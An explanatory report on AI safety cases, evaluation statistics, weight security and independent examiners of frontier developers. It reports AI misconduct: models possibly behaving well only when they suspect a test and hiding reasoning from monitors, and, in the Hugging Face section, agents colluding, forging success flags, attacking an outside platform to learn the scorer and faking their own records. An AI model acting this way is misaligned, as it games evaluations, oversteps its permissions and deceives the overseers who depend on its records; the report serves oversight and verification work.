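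Four modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness, just as five weak signals from a deceitful state count for little more than one. These four may well share one. If models had learnt to behave well whenever they suspected a test, both the experience with earlier models and the current assessment would be less informative. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, saying that awareness of evaluation may be more common than it believes.

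### The arguments of 2024 and the practice of 2026

Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer gave it away. A control argument is that the model might do harm if left alone, but monitoring and other restrictions would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do harm but reliably won't. The last type, deference, applies when people can no longer judge the system themselves and have to rely on AI advisers that have earned their trust.

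They expected developers to move through these types in order as models improved, and said the more ambitious trustworthiness arguments would probably need fundamental research advances. They seem to have forecast the vocabulary well, and possibly the order. In Anthropic's August report, the company's own model, Claude, even reviews the misalignment assessment, though this falls well short of deference because the company still makes the judgment.

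For more than a year these were only proposals. In 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the models Anthropic had deployed that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* called this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. Each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

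The proposals of 2024 focused on the decision to deploy a model, but practice has since moved towards periodic reviews of a whole company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called this much more promising for judging misalignment than examining a single model at release. By then, a company's own staff may have been using the model for months. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model, Model 2, that its employees already used heavily. AISI also observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

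Feakins and colleagues would go further and start the safety case before the developer trains anything. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that successful test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly rely on tests of the finished model. The criticism is fair, but aircraft engineers understand why a wing holds, while nobody can yet trace a model's good behaviour to particular training decisions with similar confidence.

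Some researchers doubt that safety cases are useful. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to conclude that it is. To counter this, Clymer and colleagues proposed having someone else write a "risk case" against the system, much as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Between rival states this disagreement may not matter, because the observing state's own experts will write a risk case whether or not anyone asks them to.

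### A worked case: novices and cyberattacks

A developer that wants to claim "this model does not materially help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack" must first define its terms. A novice might be someone who is comfortable with computers but has no security training. A serious attack might be one that shuts down a hospital or causes damage above a stated sum. "Materially" needs a number and a baseline. For example, the model might have to raise a novice's chance of success by less than 5 percentage points compared with using a search engine and older models. The claim must also specify the exact weights, the tools that come with them and the period it covers.

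The structure below follows the standard inability argument of Clymer and colleagues. The details are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows how a novice would try to use the model | A list of threats from outside security specialists | A real attacker uses it in a way that the list omits |
| A model that fails the practice tasks would fail in a real attack | Professionals find the practice tasks clearly easier | A model that failed the tasks helps with a real attack |
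| The testers saw the model's best performance | Scores after fine-tuning, with good tools and a large budget | An outsider gets much higher scores from the same weights |
| The best performance stays below an agreed line | Task scores and a trial with human novices | A later test crosses the line |
| The model stays as it was | Records of every version in service | The developer changes the weights, adds tools or lets customers fine-tune |
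| The weights stay with the developer | Evidence about security | Someone steals them |

Nobody can ethically test the top claim by attacking a hospital, so the developer uses proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for real attacks. Specialists build an imitation company network and set tasks that cover the different stages of an attack. The tasks should be easier than their real counterparts, because failing an easier task is good evidence that the system would fail the real one, while failing a harder task is very little evidence of that.

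The developer then has to try hard to make the model succeed. It switches off the safeguards, gives the model suitable software, allows many attempts and fine-tunes it on examples of people completing similar tasks. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues described this kind of fine-tuning as the gold standard. A model that still fails after training on the examples probably can't do the task, at least in the ways they showed. Fine-tuning also helps against a model that underperforms on purpose. The weakest part of the argument is usually the comparison between testers and attackers. A small team tests the model for a few weeks, but its users have years and may build better software around it, so the developer has to argue that its testers got close enough to the results those users would get.

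Scores from the model alone don't show what a person could do with its help, so a good case includes a trial with people. In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices try a practice attack with the model and another 100 try with ordinary tools. Four succeed in the first group and three in the second. With groups this small, the model's true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of about 6, so the trial hasn't ruled out the 5-point rise that the developer called material. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end would drop to about 3.5 points, which would rule out a 5-point rise.

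A safety margin allows for what the testers missed. Suppose specialists think a serious attack would take a professional 80 hours, and the developer requires the model to fail nearly all practice tasks that would take a professional more than 10 hours, which leaves an eightfold margin. That margin can shrink even though the model's weights don't change, because the software around them improves. If the length of task the model could finish doubled every six months as a result, the margin would disappear after three doublings, or 18 months, so the safety case should expire well before then.

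The inability case suits smaller or older models, but it is hard to see how anyone could make it for the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could already find large numbers of severe software flaws by itself in April, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 is a noticeable improvement on one of Mythos Preview's successors. For a stronger model, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop the novice, and test those safeguards instead.

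Safeguards have improved, but a safety case can't yet rely on them alone. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Even if a novice couldn't find such a method, they can copy one that an expert has posted online.

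The case also has to show that the safeguards are switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, in the area of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and revised its past risk rating. A case that assumed the classifiers were running would have been wrong during those months, even though no one had broken a promise.

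A safety case for a model with these abilities should also cover the testing itself, as hacking incidents disclosed in summer 2026 showed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cyber tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of relevant ones, and it found the fourth incident only later. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident of its own, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and resumed most evaluations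 around the start of October.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 chances to do something dangerous and it never does. If its true failure rate is p per trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

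upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If testers see no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, they would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

A failure rate of 0.1% per use would mean about 1,000 failures over a million uses and about 10,000 over ten million. Clymer and colleagues also give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable threshold, but for the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period of deployment. If a single failure were enough to cause a catastrophe and people used the model a million times, the failure rate would have to be about one in a billion per use to meet that threshold. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

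The arithmetic also depends on the trials being independent, which they rarely are. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 scenarios with 100 wordings each, and the wording hardly affects the results, the testers have run closer to 30 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%.

Attackers raise the risk further because they choose their prompts deliberately. Someone who can try 1,000 different approaches, each with a 0.1% chance of working, will succeed about 63% of the time, and can then tell everyone else what worked. The calculation doesn't cover conditions that nobody tested, such as a new language, a longer task or a new set of tools. Clymer and colleagues call one version of this problem "distribution shift", where a system is used in a different setting from the one it was tested in. They use "black swans" for inputs so rare that testers never encounter them but users eventually do.

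Testing is still useful, since 3,000 clean trials rule out a model that misbehaves once in every hundred attempts. But for very rare failures, the developer needs a reason beyond test results to expect safety, such as a safeguard that works independently of the model.

### When the model suspects a test

Everything so far assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

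In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it has this suspicion. Only the 120 of 3,000 clean trials in which it suspected nothing would then be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%. The reality is probably milder, because considering that it might be in a test is much weaker than believing it, and a well-behaved model could notice a test and act as it would have anyway. But the test record would be the same in either case.

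In an inability case, the main worry is that the model hides what it can do, and developers can counter this with fine-tuning. A trustworthiness case has no equivalent remedy, because training a model to behave well in tests might teach it to behave well only when tested.

Testers have often looked for clues in models' written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. A Chinese news account of AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.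 A model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down can also consider whether it is being tested and leave no trace of having done so.

In May, AISI's researchers predicted that models would become harder to monitor. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but doesn't expect the trend to reverse by itself. A developer can rely less on staged tests by examining records of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. This works better for common misbehaviour than for rare, serious misbehaviour.

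### METR's verdict on Anthropic's case

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", which SiliconANGLE says the company attributed to the recent cyber incidents. In October METR gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

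METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

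METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion for its own reasons, so an observer who read only the verdict would mistake it for an endorsement of Anthropic's case. Much of Anthropic's argument concerns whether its models are misaligned and whether its monitoring would catch them, while METR's agreement rests mostly on what the models can't do. METR was still relying on what Clymer and colleagues call inability. That support weakens as models become more capable, so the October verdict is little help in predicting the next one.

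The same thing had happened in the spring. Anthropic's February report argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that this finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of its own later tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. A correct conclusion may be good enough for a company even if the reasons for it aren't in the report, but it won't persuade a rival government that has only the report.

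### What redaction cost the reader

METR had much more access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time posts, and held about fifteen interviews. They also examined internal data on training, benchmarks, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

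METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes largely from a benchmark index, which had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

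In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters because bottlenecks would decide whether the acceleration continues.

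An earlier gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts shows what readers can miss. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic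 said that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

The public sentence in August was defensible, but it didn't show how close the call was. A company can withhold its training data and still publish its central estimate, the range around it and the chance that it has crossed its own threshold. Publishing those figures in August would have helped competitors very little.

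The terms of the November assessment limited the damage from redactions. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR instead of checking the argument themselves, and a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American non-profit's judgment of evidence that an American company has redacted.

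Faster progress also makes a safety case go out of date sooner. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. If METR's central estimate is right, AI now advances about as much in six months as it did in a year before October 2025, so a company would have to publish its reports twice as often to keep them as current as before.

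## Show that the models are secure

A safety case that relies on refusals or monitoring also depends on keeping the model's weights secure, because a thief can run the model without those safeguards. A thief, such as a criminal group, could then harm people in distant countries, even if the state had persuaded every other government that its companies test carefully and mean no harm.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why weights are attractive to steal. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. In 2024, running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND also counted at least one case,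 and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Even a rival government whose own spies are after the weights wants them kept from terrorists, criminals and third countries.

### Five levels, five attackers

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker they would be likely to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
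|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading cyber power on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading cyber power on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

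The levels rest on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who sometimes disagreed significantly, and published rough averages of their estimates of what each kind of attacker could do. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report lists 38 distinct kinds of attack, and its benchmarks for each level are preliminary.

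Since then, several groups have tried to turn the top level into something engineers could build. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project on hacking, physical break-ins, insiders and supply-chain tampering, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls, most of which concern buildings, hardware and staff and take years to plan. It is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and describes the result only as a system that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. A state that said its laboratories already met SL5 in 2026 would therefore need exceptionally strong evidence.

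Auditors have few settled standards for the lower security levels too. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a government framework for data-centre security. NIST's guidance on AI data centres was still an initial public draft in August, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

Developers rarely say in public which RAND level they meet. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 covered criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state programme aimed specifically at the company. *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic was franker in an October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, where it acknowledged that it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps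 in our defenses" and might do so again. Companies have a legal motive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the admission doesn't show how large the gaps are. But it does mean that observers can't take Anthropic's silence about its level as a sign that its security is adequate.

### Audits, staged attacks, controls and incident records

Since a developer can't prove directly that nobody has copied its weights, it has to show that the ways out were closed or watched.

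An independent auditor compares the developer's security arrangements with a written standard by reading policies, checking settings and interviewing staff. This can establish that the controls exist and that people follow them, at least where and when the auditor sampled, but not that they would stop an attack the standard's writers didn't anticipate. A full audit report also lists weaknesses, so publishing it before the developer repairs them would help attackers. Publishing only the scope, dates, auditor's name and overall result reveals much less.

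In a supervised attack exercise, hired specialists try to reach the model weights or a dummy file that stands in for them. For SL3, a developer can hire a team that matches the attacker in RAND's definition, which is ten professionals working for several months. Nobody can hire the SL5 attacker, though a government could ask its own intelligence service to attack its laboratories. The service would hesitate to use its best methods in front of auditors, however, and a foreign observer couldn't tell how hard it had tried. Hired teams also stay within the law, so they don't test whether an attacker could blackmail engineers or bribe chip suppliers. If they do reach the weights, others could use their report to steal them until the developer closes the route.

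Some hardware controls, such as a limit on outgoing traffic, are easier to check. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and RAND notes that this makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Suppose a model in a research cluster has 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes) of weights. Over a 10-gigabit connection, which carries 1.25 × 10⁹ bytes a second, a thief could copy them all in about 27 minutes. If a device on the only outgoing line limits traffic to 10⁶ bytes a second, the copy would take 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only six days. An examiner can test the limit without seeing the weights, but the test doesn't cover an undeclared second line or a disk that someone carries out. A data centre that serves the public can't use such a tight limit, because it has to send answers to its users. Publishing the exact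 limit would also show a thief how slowly to send the data to stay under it.

Insiders may not need to break in, so it helps to know how many people can copy the weights without anyone else's approval. If 500 people could do it, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 20 people, it falls to 2%. Nobody can measure the real probabilities, but an auditor can check who has access. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require reading its full weights, so a developer can give most staff an interface that resists copying. The developer should keep the names of those who still have full access private, since a foreign spy agency would use them as a recruiting list. The insider may also be software, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

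Incident records show how the defences performed against real intruders. A short list could mean that few intruders got in or that the developer noticed few of those who did. The record is more informative if it includes how each intrusion was discovered, including whether the developer's own monitoring caught it or an outsider reported it. However, an intruder who saw these details would learn what triggers an alarm.

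### An intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup only months old, announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. It was working under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for flaws. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models.

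Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but said it had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

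Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral offers security tools to the government and Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public. The most useful outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

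Anthropic's statement about the weights is probably true, because Cathedral would have had strong reason to announce that it had reached them. But this doesn't show that nobody could have reached them from the same starting point. Cathedral says it held back, and neither company has published an account of an attempt to go further. An examiner with logs from both companies and the software suppliers could compare what the agents did with what Anthropic noticed, and replace the word "some" in Anthropic's statement with a number.

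The case also shows how much the scope of an exercise matters. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic told the Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If the rules had covered only Anthropic's own software, the exercise might have ended without a breach, and Anthropic could have published that result in good faith.

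### A recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. The company told the FBI, which arrested one of its engineers on 9 October. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, and the trial begins on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged espionage. The judge who ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond in November said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*). Observers shouldn't count the case as an attempted theft by a foreign state unless better evidence appears.

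OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It made the statement within days of the arrest, while the FBI was still investigating. The statement would be more credible if OpenAI had told an outside examiner which logs it searched and how far back those logs went.

The criminal complaint contains evidence about OpenAI's staff controls that the company might not have volunteered. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, cameras recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although the engineer had no authority to enter it. The room had no camera at the time. However, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI dates the installation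 to around 28 September, so its staff may have found the recorder within about two days. Opposing lawyers can challenge this evidence at trial, which doesn't happen to a company's own incident report.

A certificate that the model weights were stored securely would have been accurate throughout, because the room held conversations, not weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques for building better models, which are scattered through code, documents and people's heads. Some can leak in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report identifies 44 ways to obtain these techniques and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting them. Cathedral's access to staff messages is the same kind of problem. In both cases, the developer could be right that its weights were secure and still have lost something valuable.

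### A certificate, a report to an ally, or a rival's visit

A state can put the same evidence into a public certificate, a confidential report or an inspection, and each suits a different observer. A certificate that gives the security level, the scope, the dates and the auditor's name can reassure voters and customers without helping an attacker much. But its readers have to trust the auditor, and a foreign government will ask who chose and paid the firm.

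A state can also tell an ally which controls failed, give it the repair dates, and let its specialists question the people who did the work. This is the best evidence of the three for anyone considering sharing chips or models. However, it creates another copy of a sensitive document, which is only as safe as the ally's networks and would interest both saboteurs and thieves.

A rival's inspectors may work for the kind of attacker that SL5 is meant to stop. A state could still let a rival check the more modest claim that its defences would stop criminals. The two governments might jointly choose a private team from a third country to run the SL3 exercise, and receive only the result and an agreed description of the scope. The rival's own staff could confirm some of the physical controls through managed access, meaning inspection under rules that keep unrelated secrets covered. Neither method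 would require the state to reveal its defences against intelligence services.

A rival state may already have better evidence than any inspection could supply about whether the model weights are safe from its own spies. If they have tried to steal the weights for two years and failed, it knows the defences are good. If they succeeded, it knows the claim that the weights are secure is false, and it has a strong reason to keep that secret.

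### Copying a model through its answers

Through a process called distillation, a competitor can put millions of questions to a model through its ordinary public service and train another model on the answers. This produces an imitation rather than an exact copy and doesn't require access to the weights, but the imitation may lack the original's safeguards. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach the highest security level, lists distillation among the attacks specific to AI. RAND's 2024 report excluded the misuse of legitimate access from its scope.

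Limits on outgoing traffic hardly help, because the company sells the model's answers. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example.

American developers have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling their models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed to a model, because the model's developer also does its own research.

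Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, so the accusations could all be true without the American weights ever having left their data centres. But the accusations make it harder for Washington to claim that American models are secure, since they imply that American companies couldn't prevent the copying. A state that wants credit for limiting distillation would have to show how its companies check customers' identities, detect bulk questioning and close accounts. Observers should expect these measures to make distillation slower and more expensive but not to stop it, because a determined competitor can spread its questions over many accounts.

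### A weak claim and a strong one

A government might claim that its developers protect their models to the highest standards. A stronger claim would be that, from March to August, every full copy of model M's weights stayed in two registered data centres, whose defences would have stopped a criminal group of ten professionals with $1 million. The table compares the evidence that might accompany each claim.

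| Point at issue | Evidence for the weak claim | Evidence for the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A published security policy | An auditor's list of every copy, including backups |
| Whether the defences work | A certificate with no stated scope | An exercise by an outside team of the stated size, free to go through suppliers |
| Whether a copy left | "We know of no theft" | Six months of outgoing traffic records, which an outside party kept |
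| Insiders | "We vet our staff" | An access list, and a staged attempt by one employee to copy a dummy file |
| Past intrusions | Those already in the news | A full log, with how each came to light, lodged with the auditor |
| What the claim leaves out | Nothing stated | State attackers, stolen know-how and distillation |

Careful and careless governments would both make the weak claim, so an observer who gave it a 50% chance of being true beforehand should stay at about 50%. For the strong claim, suppose that adequate defences survive the exercise 90% of the time and inadequate ones 30%. A pass would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. A second pass, against an unrelated team, would raise it to 90%. If the second team repeated the first team's methods, however, the estimate should barely rise above 75%.

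## Bring in outside examiners

The strongest security evidence comes from outsiders, such as hired attackers, auditors and those who keep the traffic records. Their findings are credible only if the developer let them see what they needed and couldn't control what they reported.

### What each kind of access can test

Most outside testers get black-box access, which means they can question a model and read its answers. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), they generally can't inspect its weights, training data or algorithms. Black-box access is enough to find out whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. It doesn't show what a thief could make the model do by fine-tuning it, or whether customers are getting the model that was tested.

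| Access | Claims it can test | What the examiner could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer's reports are consistent with its own rules | Anything the developer left out |
| Questions to the model | The safeguards resist attack | Abilities behind the safeguards, or a substituted model |
| Internal records | The published results are complete | Events that nobody recorded |
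| Staff interviews | People follow the written procedures | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| The weights | The model lacks a dangerous ability even after fine-tuning | Other models that the developer runs |

The access an examiner needs depends on the claim being checked, and more access isn't always better. An examiner who has only a model's weights can learn a great deal about that model but can't discover a failed test that the developer withheld. An examiner doesn't need the weights to check that they are secure, and handing over a copy would make them less secure. Interviews often matter because staff can tell the examiner which records to request.

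Examiners also need time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but its investigators had only six days at OpenAI that summer to look into a far more confusing event.

### Who pays, who asks, who publishes and who can refuse

An examiner with good access may still depend on the company it examines for income. Under California's SB 813, a September 2026 law on independent AI verifiers, a verifier may take payment from the developer at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). That rule bars the most direct way to buy a favorable result, but a verifier who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. A state could remove that incentive by charging every developer a levy and assigning the examiners itself, though a foreign observer would then worry about the state's influence.

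The choice of questions can matter more than the examiner's fee, because a truthful answer to a narrow question may mislead. Publication rights also matter. An examiner should at least be free to disclose any redactions, as METR was at Anthropic.

A developer that can turn examiners away can choose to be examined only when it expects to do well. Examiners should be able to refuse bad terms, which is difficult if their work depends on being invited back.

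### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into practice software through a specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

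The trouble began with tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to forge the "flag", a piece of data meant to prove success, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up a transcript check, so the forged flags could have passed anyway.

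METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined in, though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR reviewed, contain faked entries. All the fakes METR spotted were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones that it had missed. Examiners of AI agents therefore have to consider who, including the agents themselves, could have altered the records.

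Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, or search the company's systems themselves.

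For the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this, it concluded that it had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other examiners could copy the method, which uses one set of records to test whether another is complete.

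METR charged no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) presents the credits as a problem for METR's independence. A bigger problem may be that METR used them to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, because there was far too much text for METR to read itself. The same model accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. METR reports that the model made errors METR didn't notice for some time, and that it can't rule out that the model lied. METR couldn't have used a competitor's model without sending OpenAI's secrets to the competitor, but it could have gotten a second opinion by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on OpenAI's own machines.

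OpenAI also had a large say in what METR examined. It set the dates that METR could cover, and it agreed with METR on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the intruders got and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would help. They also left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

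OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the outline of the terms. It allowed METR to quote thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning directly, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the places METR marks.

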